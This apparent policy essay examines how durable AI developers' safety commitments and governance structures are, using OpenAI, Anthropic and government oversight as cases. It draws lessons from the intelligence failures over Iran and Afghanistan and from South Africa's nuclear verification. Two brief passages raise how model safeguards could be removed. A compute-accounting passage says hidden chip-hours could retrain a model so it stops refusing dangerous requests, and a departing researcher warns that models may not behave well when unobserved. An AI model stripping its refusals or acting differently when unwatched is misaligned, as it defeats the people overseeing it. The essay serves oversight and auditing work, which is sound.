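On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the right to do this without giving notice or consulting investors, and in June Altman had said it was important that the board could fire him. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and offered them all jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

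OpenAI as a business proved very stable, but the board's power to dismiss the chief executive failed as a safeguard the first time the board used it. An official who had read only the company's legal documents would have thought the board could dismiss him with few consequences. The actual consequences depended on his popularity and on an offer from Microsoft, a funder with no seat on the board. The question about rules therefore has to cover how people with no formal power under those rules could respond when they are used.

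The employees' letter may have been a cascade of the kind Kuran describes. Each signature made the next one safer and made refusing more conspicuous. Staff also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. The letter therefore doesn't show how many of them privately wanted Altman back.

An outside law firm hired by OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. The crisis therefore provides little evidence about how safe OpenAI's models were in 2023, but it strongly suggests that the chief executive was hard for anyone to overrule.

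In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring under which the nonprofit would hold shares in the business but no longer control it. The company said it needed much more capital than it had expected and that investors on that scale wanted ordinary shares. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The final restructuring, completed that October, gave the nonprofit about 26 per cent of the company and the power to appoint its directors. It also gave Microsoft about 27 per cent and removed the cap on investors' profits.

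The two attorneys general attached conditions to their approval. On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. These rules should be harder to drop than the old board's informal promises, because an official outside the company can object. But they have no record of holding up under pressure. OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and an official should ask who made that decision. If it was management, the committee's power to overrule management remains untested.

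### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has tried to solve the same problem with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The five trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors it elects.

A trust entitled to elect most of a company's board may not have a majority in practice. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found in October that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, two of whom were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Because the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, Dario Amodei would have won if the board had split along those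 lines.

When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it gave its seven co-founders a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, but no vote on the trust's four directors. Even so, thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop some company decisions, but calls the trust opaque. In early October the agreement that governs the trust was not public. An official should ask for its full text, and above all for the terms on which others can amend or dissolve it.

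The new structure would give governments good notice if the founders left. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if the company that holds the special share has fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears. At least five of the seven founders would have to leave, and a government would then have about a year and a half to prepare. However, the seven founded Anthropic together and grew rich from it, so they are not seven independent checks on one another.

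Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that shareholders have to take the founders' good intentions on faith. Anthropic declined to comment, citing legal restrictions on companies about to go public. Weak shareholders are partly an advantage for a government that wants Anthropic to keep an expensive promise, because they cannot force the founders to break it. But shareholders who would prefer caution also cannot stop the founders from breaking it.

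The trust's value therefore depends heavily on whether its directors would oppose the founders. thezvi says the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. OpenAI's board also looked powerful until it acted, so an official could ask Anthropic for an example of an important decision that the trust's directors blocked or changed.

### The policy that Anthropic rewrote

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It replaced that policy in February 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the changes. The company now has to make a "strong argument" that the risk is acceptable, rather than meet fixed safety levels with required protections. The new policy drops the tests for cyberattack skills and the extra checks that a set increase in training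 computation used to trigger. It adds regular risk reports, a public roadmap of safety goals, and points at which senior executives, the board and the trust can veto a major advance in capabilities.

Anthropic says it made the change because the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while less careful ones went ahead. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argues that the new version still achieves the policy's original aims, including pushing the company to reduce risks and building wider agreement about what those risks are. thezvi disagrees and calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and judges its own arguments.

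Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is coherent, and an official may agree with it, but the company already had rivals when it made the commitment in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that point approached. Anthropic can reply that it had hoped other developers would follow its example, a strategy Amodei calls a "race to the top".

In September 2025, when the commitment was two years old, the rule of succession would have given it a one-in-four chance of ending within a year. It ended five months later. One case cannot validate the rule, but an official who used it would have done better than one who assumed the commitment was permanent.

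Governments may not get advance warning of such changes. California's SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days after materially changing its safety framework to publish the new version and explain the change. The requirement covers only the framework a company uses to comply with the law, and Anthropic has written a separate one for that purpose. According to thezvi, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that this document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends it, again on grounds of flexibility. An official who relies on a company policy should therefore record the document, its version, and whether any law requires the company to follow it.

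### What the stock-market listing changes

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed confidential draft papers for a listing, and trading began less than six months later. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, and that its improved finances only strengthened its resolve.

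Anthropic can afford to delay a model. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion from the listing. It has also warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, which makes it harder for them to complain if it does.

But Anthropic has also committed to buy or lease about $895 billion of computing power and other infrastructure, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's cash would cover about three years of payments at that level, but the payments will presumably rise. Many of the contracts oblige it to pay whether or not it uses the computers. A short delay to one model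 would hardly matter, because older models would keep bringing in revenue, but a pause of a year or more while rivals released better models could do the company serious financial harm.

According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that slowing down at the frontier has to happen across the industry. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary. When a speech and a prospectus conflict, the prospectus is usually more reliable, because a false statement there carries more legal risk. An official could ask Anthropic to say in writing whether it would delay a model it considered unsafe if a competitor was about to release a similar one.

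Anthropic also depends on its funders more than their voting rights suggest. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in the company worth more than $100 billion, with almost no voting rights, but both supply it with computing power. About 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft's role in OpenAI's crisis showed how much influence a supplier can have without a vote.

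### The resignations of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 a growing number of AI researchers resigned from leading developers in protest. thezvi calls this a "preference cascade", a term for the process in Kuran's model, and says a former employee named Coxon set it off.

David Robinson, one of those who left, had spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches, which governments read. He said that the company was not nearly careful enough and that the problem was its culture more than any particular rule. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met there had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also argued that nobody yet knows how to make sure more capable models behave well when people aren't looking.

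Robinson's account is credible partly because of his position and partly because his complaint is undramatic. He asks for practices that airports already follow, and he does not expect AI to wipe out humanity. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, publicly called the central criticism "substantial and correct", but argued that the company's practices had been good enough for the weaker models of a year earlier. Another employee defended OpenAI's approach of releasing models step by step and learning from the results, calling it a great success.

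It is somewhat reassuring that a current employee could publicly agree with a departing critic. But OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week, and an official would need to know why. If they had leaked secrets, the official could learn little from the dismissals about whether staff can dissent. If they had only objected to a decision, their colleagues would have learned to keep quiet, and future silence from OpenAI's staff would be weaker evidence that they had no concerns.

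It is too early to say that a cascade has passed its tipping point. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so even several dozen resignations across the industry would be a tiny share of the workforce. But that is little reassurance, because in Kuran's example a small change can raise the number of protesters in a group of ten from one to nine. It is more useful to ask what might lower many people's thresholds at once.

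Money is one thing that could weaken the arrangement. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders cannot sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, or until about 18 May 2027. After that, many employees will be rich enough to leave without worrying about their next salary. Some will leave because they disagree with the company and others because they want time off, so a wave of departures next summer will be harder to interpret than this autumn's resignations. An official could prepare by asking now which people are essential to keeping the promises that matter, and who would replace them.

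### Public overseers change too

The same five questions apply to governments' own arrangements. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, because he considered it a barrier to innovation. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months, and the president was able to end it alone and without notice.

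Testing offices have lasted longer than the policies around them. The US AI Safety Institute's first director left in February 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that censorship and regulation had for too long been imposed under the guise of national security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. Both offices kept testing frontier models. Foreign governments could still rely on them for most evidence about hacking, but had to look elsewhere for tests of discrimination.

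Voluntary accords are weaker because they depend on both sides staying interested. Any of the six companies in the White House accord of September 2026 could leave without paying a fine. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the next president may not want to enforce a predecessor's one-page agreement.

Laws are harder to undo, and their main advantage for an official is that changes to them come with warning. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Those who relied on the rules could read the proposal and argue against it while legislators debated it. US state laws are also vulnerable to Congress, which could override them even if legislators in California and New York still supported them.

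Governments have financial conflicts of interest too. A country that wants data centres, or whose pension funds hold AI companies' shares, has a reason to go easy on the companies it oversees. Few people do this oversight, and developers can offer them much higher salaries. An official should therefore ask how many people in the responsible office could carry out a test, and what would happen if two of them left.

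Combining arrangements can make a promise much less secure if it needs all of them, or much more secure if any one is enough. Suppose that a company's policy and a government's oversight each have a one-in-five chance of breaking down next year, and that the two risks are independent. If the promise needs both, because the company's managers will keep it only while somebody is checking, it has a 36 per cent chance of failing. If either is enough, because the government would enforce the promise even if the company dropped its policy, the chance is 4 per cent. But the risks are seldom independent. For example, a race with a foreign rival could lead a company to drop its policy and a government to stop enforcing the law at the same time.

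## What happened when governments backed regimes they could not see into

Governments have often misjudged how long a foreign regime would last, and the mistake does the most harm when they have armed the regime and made plans that depended on it. The United States did both in Iran before 1979 and in Afghanistan before 2021, and each time its ally collapsed much faster than American officials expected. Investigators then examined what those officials had known, so both cases are unusually well documented.

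### Iran's "island of stability"

On 31 December 1977 President Jimmy Carter dined in Tehran with Iran's ruler, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. In his toast, he called Iran "an island of stability", spoke of Iranians' love for the Shah, and mentioned the thousands of friendly people he had seen along the road that day (Carter, 1977, *Toasts of the President and the Shah at a State Dinner*).

The president's toast was a courtesy and is poor evidence of what he believed, but American analysts were just as confident in private. About two years before the Shah went into exile, the State Department's intelligence bureau predicted "relatively clear sailing until at least the mid-1980s", according to *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* (Byrne, 2019). The bureau also described him as in fine health, but he had cancer, which almost nobody knew.

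Protests began a week after the toast, when a newspaper insulted Ruhollah Khomeini, a senior cleric whom the Shah had exiled in the 1960s. They spread from the religious town of Qom to the rest of the country. Yet in August 1978 the CIA concluded that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation", according to Balzer's *Policy, Perception, and Misperception* (2019). Lim's *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran* reports that a month later the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Shah was likely to stay actively in power for ten more years. The Shah left Iran for good in January 1979, and Khomeini took power on 11 February.

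The CIA asked Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how governments misread each other, to work out with the analyst John Devlin what had gone wrong in its analysis of Iran. They judged the agency's analysts only on the information available at the time. Devlin and Jervis (1979), in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, mid-1977*, did not find that the analysts had overlooked a large body of evidence. The analysts went wrong because most of them had believed before the crisis began that the Shah was strong and his opponents were weak and divided.

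### A belief that almost nothing could disprove

The analysts were also optimistic because they expected the Shah to use massive force if the danger became serious, and they expected the opposition to split. Both expectations were plausible, but Devlin and Jervis point out that almost nothing short of the regime's near-collapse could have counted against either. If the Shah held back after a riot, analysts could conclude that he did not consider it serious, and if his opponents were united, analysts could still expect them to split later.

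The two beliefs were also hard to reconcile. A crackdown would probably unite the opposition, while waiting for it to split would let the protests grow and make a crackdown harder. No CIA paper in this period focused on whether the Shah would use force or whether anyone could overthrow him.

An explicit forecast would have made the problem easier to notice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts were 90 per cent sure the Shah would crack down if he felt threatened, and that, if they were right, there was a 30 per cent chance he would do so in any month of serious unrest. After six such months without a crackdown, their confidence should have fallen to 51 per cent, because the initial odds of 9 to 1 are multiplied by 0.7 each month. Without such an estimate, each month of restraint looked like another month in which he had not yet needed to act.

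Balzer argues that American analysts treated two episodes from the Shah's past as evidence that he would use force, although someone else had done so for him both times. In 1953, during an American and British coup meant to strengthen him, the Shah fled the country, and a general restored order. When Khomeini's followers filled the streets in 1963, the prime minister, Asadollah Alam, ordered troops to fire.

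The CIA had once understood the Shah's character better. *Prospects for Iran* (1961), a CIA estimate for policymakers, noted that the Shah, unlike his father, was "not a strong and ruthless ruler" and seemed deeply insecure. By 1978 people who met him were again reporting that he was depressed and uncertain. CIA analysts passed on some of these reports from late August, but did not ask what his mood implied for a crackdown.

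### How little the analysts could see

The CIA had two political analysts and two economic analysts working on Iran, and the two pairs rarely talked to each other. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, adds that almost no American officials in Iran spoke good Farsi. Their few contacts in the opposition came mostly from the secular middle class, which played only a small part in the revolution. Cassettes of Khomeini's speeches circulated freely. The CIA's leading Iran analyst told colleagues in Tehran where in the bazaar they might find some, but Washington received only one.

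As a result, analysts misunderstood what made Khomeini popular. They described his movement as a religious reaction against modern life and thought few students or professionals would join it. But he also attacked corruption, the gap between rich and poor, and foreign influence, and Iranians wrote slogans on walls calling for the death of the "American Shah". The agency's analysts never mentioned nationalism as a source of his support.

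A common explanation is that the United States promised the Shah it would avoid his opponents and relied on SAVAK, his secret police, for information. Byrne finds considerable truth in the first part. Jervis disputes the second, because almost none of the reports he read on Iran's internal politics came from SAVAK. He also found no sign that American officials had asked to study the opposition more closely or complained of restrictions. If he is right, SAVAK mostly left the analysts uninformed rather than misleading them. Senior officials apparently didn't realise this. Robert Bowie, who ran the CIA's analytical branch, thought his analysts had gone wrong by relying on SAVAK, so he probably overestimated how much they knew.

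The agency's routines made these gaps hard to notice. Its daily bulletin for officials mostly ran short items about the latest events. In mid-September several of these items implied that the Shah's attempt to win over moderate clerics would fail, but readers saw them one at a time and had to draw that conclusion themselves. Work on a longer national estimate dragged on through the summer. Devlin and Jervis found that its contributors had largely just combined their sections without challenging one another, and that much of the later effort went into small changes of wording.

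### Whether better intelligence would have helped

CIA officials disagreed about the study, and Jervis prints their comments in his book. Bowie, who had commissioned it, thought it suffered from hindsight and treated the revolution as more inevitable than it was. Klaus Knorr, a reviewer for the agency, called it a fine report but a little too harsh. William Leonhart complained that it never settled whether a better analyst could have foreseen the outcome, and noted that no other country's intelligence service seemed to have done much better.

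Another reviewer, Palmer, called Iran "considerably more" a failure of policy than of intelligence. Balzer makes the same case at length. The State Department's analysts had been more pessimistic than the CIA's since January, when they judged that the Shah's religious opponents were in their strongest position since 1963. In early September Gary Sick, the White House official responsible for Iran, warned Carter that the country could be ripe for revolution. On 8 September soldiers fired on a crowd in Tehran, killing 87 people by the government's count and thousands by the opposition's. Yet Carter's senior officials held no policy meetings on Iran between late August and late October.

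Balzer thinks this was the last chance to push the Shah into sharing power with the moderates, whose leaders sided publicly with Khomeini at the end of October. Jervis doubts that a better policy existed. Reform from above often destroys the regime that attempts it, and by November the Americans had almost no options left.

Balzer's claim that officials had enough warning to reconsider is better supported. But even the State Department's analysts put the chance that the Shah would have to abdicate by 1985 at less than even. An open-minded reader of everything available in September would have seen a serious risk, but would hardly have predicted that he would be gone within four months. Jervis similarly argues that better analysis would have made the CIA's judgements less certain but would not have reversed them.

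Policy also affected what analysts felt able to write. American diplomats were urging the Shah to keep liberalising, while the CIA assumed that he would crack down if necessary. Its analysts never pointed out the conflict, because the rules barred them from commenting on American policy. When Jervis asked them about it, they were startled and said they hadn't noticed.

Early in 1978, a senior official named Blee proposed calling the national estimate "Iran: How Reliable an Ally?" He recalled that the Pentagon's representatives had orders to oppose the title because it seemed to cast doubt on arming Iran. Jervis found no sign that analysts had hidden their doubts to please anyone, but Blee's account suggests that some questions were unwelcome even before analysts tried to answer them.

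### Afghanistan's missing soldiers

In Afghanistan, the Americans had far more access. They trained the army and police, stationed advisers with Afghan units for years, and paid most of the security forces' bills, spending almost $90 billion. In 2008 Congress also created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to find out what the money was buying. But the United States still depended on the Afghans to report how many soldiers and police they had.

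An Afghan commander who reported more men received more pay, food and fuel. He could keep the share of any who had deserted, died or never existed, whom Afghans called "ghost" soldiers. A ministry in Kabul added his figure to those of other commanders and drew salaries, largely from foreign money. The American command used the ministry's total in its own reports, which members of Congress and the president used to judge the war. The number looked more official at each step, although nobody had counted the men again.

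In two 2015 reports, one on the Afghan police and one on the army, SIGAR's auditors found that units recorded much of their attendance by hand, with little American oversight. Nearly a fifth of the police received their wages in cash from an intermediary, who might take as much as half. In 2016 SIGAR warned that neither the American nor the Afghan government knew how many soldiers and police were available for duty.

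The American command responded in early 2017 by ending payment for about 30,000 suspected ghost soldiers. In 2019 it began counting only people whose identities it had validated in a new electronic payroll system, and the official strength fell by about 42,000, or 13 per cent. Most of that drop came from the change in method, so the earlier total had been too high. The new system still could not show whether a soldier with fingerprints on file had reported for duty on a given day.

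By spring 2021 the official size of the Afghan forces was about 300,000. On 8 July President Joe Biden compared that figure with roughly 75,000 Taliban fighters and said the Taliban were highly unlikely to take over the whole country. They entered Kabul on 15 August. Khalid Payenda, who had resigned as Afghan finance minister days earlier, later told the BBC that most of the 300,000 had not existed and that the true number might have been only a sixth of the official one, or about 50,000, which is fewer than the Taliban had. Payenda had good reason to blame the generals, and his estimate implies a far larger gap than earlier American corrections had found. But he also said the government got its figures by asking the commander in each province how many men he had.

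### Ratings that changed as the war went badly

Troop numbers are a poor measure of whether soldiers can fight, so the Americans and their allies also graded Afghan units. In 2010 SIGAR examined the grading system in use since 2005 and found it unreliable. Some units had deteriorated after earning the top grade, including a district police force in the north that barely functioned.

The allied command replaced the system that year. In 2011 it renamed the new top grade from "independent" to "independent with advisers". More units then reached it, and the GAO found that the easier definition explained part of the improvement. Another system followed in 2013. Some of these changes had good reasons, since the first system was poor and the allies had fewer advisers in the field each year. But after every change, new grades could not be compared with earlier ones, so nobody could use them to tell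 whether the Afghan army was better in 2014 than in 2009.

The public then lost access to much of the data. In October 2014 the command classified its summary of the Afghan forces' capability, which SIGAR had published for years. In January 2015 it classified far more, then reversed most of that decision within days. In 2017 it withheld figures on casualties, strength and readiness, partly at the Afghan government's request. In 2019 it stopped assessing how many districts the government controlled. The last published assessment, for October 2018, put the government's share at about 54 per cent.

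The command argued that casualty figures could help the enemy and that the district assessments were of little use to its commander. The argument about casualties is reasonable, but the Taliban already knew which districts they held. John Sopko, the inspector general, told reporters shortly before Kabul fell that the military had changed its standards whenever his office looked, and had finally classified the assessments. The president and officials with security clearances could still read most of the data, but the outside readers most likely to object no longer could.

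Bad figures were only part of the reason for the collapse. In its February 2023 post-mortem, SIGAR gave most weight to the American decision to leave, under an agreement that President Donald Trump's government signed with the Taliban in February 2020. The United States carried out 7,423 air strikes in 2019, the most in at least a decade, but only 1,631 in 2020, almost half of them before the agreement. The foreign contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft left in 2021. SIGAR also blamed President Ashraf Ghani for replacing commanders too often and choosing loyalists. Many of the soldiers who did exist gave up without a fight because they expected everyone else to do the same, much as in the threshold model of revolutions.

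As in Iran, officials had received warnings. In April 2021 the US intelligence agencies said publicly that the Afghan government would struggle to hold off the Taliban without the coalition's support. By June, according to press reports, some analysts thought it could fall within six months of the withdrawal. Biden therefore decided knowing that the government might well fall, but almost everyone expected the fall to take longer than it did. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said afterwards that he had seen nothing to suggest a collapse in 11 days.

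### Regimes that outlived the forecasts

American analysts had already tried being much quicker to predict the Shah's collapse, which these two cases alone might seem to recommend. *Stability of the Shah Questioned* (Norouzi, 2017) shows that officials briefed the National Security Council in April 1960 on "considerable dissatisfaction" with his dictatorial role and with corruption. The February 1961 estimate called profound political and social change "virtually inevitable" and unlikely to be gradual. That May, after the largest demonstrations in Tehran for years, *Short-Term Outlook for Iran* (1961) warned that pressure on the regime might be reaching a critical point and raised the chance of a military coup.

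The Shah then ruled for almost 18 more years. It is hard to say how wrong the analysts had been, because the February estimate also put the odds against an upheaval "in the next year or so" and never said that the Shah himself was bound to fall. After the revolution, Knorr reread the estimates of the early 1960s, took them to mean that a violent upheaval was almost certain in the long run, and judged them "very good". Bowie remembered the estimates of that period as having "cried wolf" for nearly twenty years, which must have made later analysts doubt themselves. Both descriptions are possible because the boldest forecast had no date, so officials could not have used it to decide anything in 1961 and nobody could have shown it to be false by 1970.

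The American embassy in Tehran made a more useful forecast. Wailes (1958), in *Telegram From the Embassy in Iran to the Department of State*, reported that the Shah could stay in power "indefinitely though precariously". The telegram listed what would change that view: an assassination, a serious campaign against him from Iraq, or the appearance of "hitherto invisible leadership talent" among his opponents. Khomeini fitted the last description well, but the analysts in 1978 had no such list.

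By the late 1960s the CIA had become much more confident in the Shah. *The Shah's Increasing Assurance*, by the Office of National Estimates, describes how he had removed every senior figure with an independent power base and filled parliament with nonentities. Analysts understandably counted this as strength, but it may also have left him with fewer people who could do what the general had done in 1953 and Alam in 1963.

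Forecasters have been wrong about North Korea more often than they were about the Shah. By 1996, Soviet aid had ended, the country's founder, Kim Il-sung, had been dead for two years, and a famine was killing at least several hundred thousand people. That year the American commander in South Korea told Congress that the question was how and when the North would disintegrate, not whether. In 1997 the CIA consulted a panel of experts, most of whom doubted that the regime could last more than five years. The regime was still in power in 2025, under Kim's grandson. The experts could see the hunger and the ruined economy, but they had much less evidence about whether the army and the police would stay loyal.

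Afghanistan also has a counterexample. In March 1988 American intelligence agencies predicted that Mohammad Najibullah's communist government would not last long after Soviet troops withdrew, even with continued Soviet aid. The last troops left in February 1989. Najibullah outlasted the Soviet Union and fell in April 1992, a few months after the aid stopped. An analyst who remembered this in 2021 could reasonably have expected Ghani's government to last a year or two.

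### What studying only failures hides

Post-mortems usually begin with a disaster, which makes their lessons look stronger than they are. CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran*, a 1984 memorandum, belongs to a review of judgements "preceding significant historical failures", so its cases were chosen by how they ended. Jervis admits that his own book has this weakness. A study of failures alone cannot show whether a supposed cause was just as common in successes.

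Suppose a government backs 100 regimes and five fall within a year. Its diplomats had little contact with the opposition in all five, but also in 70 of the 95 regimes that survived. Lack of contact therefore raises the chance of a fall only from 5 per cent to 6.7 per cent (5 in 75). A sign present in four of the five failures but only ten of the survivors would be far more useful, because it raises the chance to 29 per cent (4 in 14). A post-mortem of the five failures alone would make the lack of contact look decisive and rank the more useful sign below it.

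The CIA's *Post-Mortem on SNIE 34-58* (1958) complained of too little information about the membership, organisation and capabilities of the Shah's opponents in Iran. Devlin and Jervis made much the same complaint 21 years later. The Americans were therefore poorly informed throughout the long period when the Shah survived, so their ignorance cannot explain why he fell when he did, though it helps explain why they were surprised.

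The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz have catalogued 280 autocratic regimes that held power between 1946 and 2010. In an average year, roughly one in twenty ended. At that rate, a regime has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten years and about a 40 per cent chance of surviving 18. The risk differs considerably between regimes, so these figures are only starting points for estimating how long a particular one will last.

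The Shah's survival from 1961 to 1979 was not much less likely than a coin toss, so it did not refute the pessimists or prove that he was strong. In September 1978 the Pentagon forecast that he would stay in power for another ten years. That would have been only moderately likely for an average autocrat in a quiet year, and Iran had been in turmoil since January. An analyst who had written "the Shah will not fall this year" every January from 1961 to 1979 would have been right 18 times out of 19 but would have given no warning in 1979. Devlin and Jervis accept that the dominant view is usually correct. They still wanted analysts to set out the alternatives, with the evidence for each, because doing so improves the analysis even when analysts keep the dominant view.

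The table applies the same test to the warning signs in Iran and Afghanistan. It covers only a handful of regimes, so a "yes" in the last column shows that a regime can show the sign and still survive, but not how often this happens.

| Warning sign | Visible at the time? | Also present in regimes that survived? |
|---|---|---|
| The backer knows little about the opposition | Yes; the CIA complained of it in 1958 | Yes: Iran for the next 20 years; North Korea, where the US has no embassy |
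| Large protests | Yes, from January 1978 | Yes: Iran in 1961 and 1963 |
| Economic trouble | Yes in Iran, though analysts seldom linked it to politics | Yes: Iran in 1961; North Korea in a far worse form |
| The ruler shrinks from using force | Partly; reports on the Shah's mood reached Washington in 1978 | Yes: the Shah in 1953 and 1963, when others acted for him |
| Rival opponents unite behind one leader | Only from late October 1978 | Not in Iran in 1961, when the nationalists were split and lacked a leader |
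| The ruler is secretly ill | No; almost nobody knew of the Shah's cancer | Yes: North Korea's Kim Jong-il reportedly had a stroke in 2008, and his family kept power |
| Troop numbers come from commanders who profit from inflating them | Yes; SIGAR reported it in 2015 | Only for a time: Kabul's government lasted six more years |
| The backer changes its ratings or withholds them | Yes, from 2010 | Only for a time: the same government lasted 11 more years |
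| The backer withdraws its forces | Yes; the US announced its dates | Only for a time: Najibullah lasted three years while Soviet aid continued |

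## What changes when an institution is built to be checked

The US government relied on Afghan commanders to report how many soldiers they had because nobody else could count them. A government that relies on an AI developer can instead ask the developer to set up its records, access rights and reporting channels so that an outsider can check its statements without relying on its goodwill. Seven features make an institution audit-ready in this way, and each addresses a different doubt.

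| Feature | Doubt it removes | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Records made at the time and hard to alter | Whether the company rewrote its account after something went wrong | Whether the entries were true, and whether staff recorded everything |
| Complete inventory of models and computing use | Whether the auditor saw only the best-behaved models | Whether the listed models are safe; runs small enough to hide in the measurement error |
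| Standing right of entry | Whether the company admits outsiders only when it expects a good result | Whether the visitors know what to look for |
| Separation between those who build and those who approve | Whether the people who approve a release also gain from it | Whether the approvers know enough, or answer to the same boss |
| Protected channels for staff | Whether fear explains a lack of complaints | Problems that no employee has noticed |
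| Auditor's right to publish | Whether unfavourable findings stay secret | Whether the auditor looked in the right place |
| Duty to correct faults | Whether a finding changes anything | Whether the repair works |

Most of these features are weak alone. An auditor who can enter at any time but has no inventory doesn't know which systems to ask for, and one who has excellent records but no right to publish may be the only outsider who ever learns of a fault. A government that cannot get all seven at once should probably start with the records and the inventory, because a company that grants access later still cannot go back and record what it failed to record at the time.

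### South Africa's uranium accounts

In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling of the seven nuclear devices that South Africa had built or begun. Workers melted down the weapons-grade uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation by September 1991, days before South Africa accepted full inspections by the IAEA. The inventory it then submitted did not mention the weapons, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, and de Klerk revealed the programme only in March 1993. Kelley (2023), who was the one weapons engineer on the inspection team, points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa had no duty to explain where the uranium had come from.

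Natural uranium contains a known share of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant only moves that isotope from one batch to another, so whatever enters the plant has to turn up in its products, waste or losses. In 1992 the inspectors reported apparent discrepancies in this balance at two plants, but no sign of a weapons programme. They went back to many thousands of operating records from the older plant, including those on shutdowns and chemical losses. By September 1993 they had explained enough of the gap to judge that plant's output consistent with its input, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

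Those records were good evidence because staff had made them to run the plant, years before anyone expected an inspector to read them. The inspectors could also compare two sets of records for the same uranium, because the Atomic Energy Corporation produced it and a separate state company, Armscor, built most of the weapons. Both bodies belonged to the same government, but a forger would have had to make both sets agree.

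Where records were missing, the inspectors had to take South Africa's word. Nobody had kept accounts of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, because staff considered it an ordinary metal of little value. The government had also destroyed most of its classified documents by the day before de Klerk's announcement. Under two agreed exceptions to South Africa's invitation, the inspectors could not investigate its foreign suppliers or the military systems that would have delivered the weapons. Kelley considers both limits reasonable and says they did not stop the team from resolving its questions.

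An AI auditor can use the same arithmetic on computing power. A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its inventory of training runs, experiments and customer use accounts for 97 per cent of them, about 2.2 million chip-hours remain unexplained. With the chips and efficiency assumed earlier, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 per cent of the threshold in California's SB 53. This is far too little to train a new frontier model from scratch, so the inventory rules out a large secret model. But it is more than enough to retrain an existing model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the inventory can't rule that out.

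South Africa's openness saved a lot of work. Kelley estimates that resolving the weapons question took about 30 person-days in the field, plus hundreds more for the uranium accounts. In Iraq, over the same period, inspectors could legally go anywhere and question anyone, but they needed a quasi-military operation and met years of obstruction. This compares only two countries, and willingness to cooperate probably explains more of the difference than the records do. South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it. Even so, it took the IAEA until 2010 to formally conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

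The IAEA kept its inspection reports within a small group in Vienna, lost the files on daily operations in the late 1990s, and shredded some of them after they turned up in 2008. Nobody can now reconstruct in detail what the inspectors saw. An AI auditor who is allowed to publish only a summary should at least deposit the full working papers with a second body.

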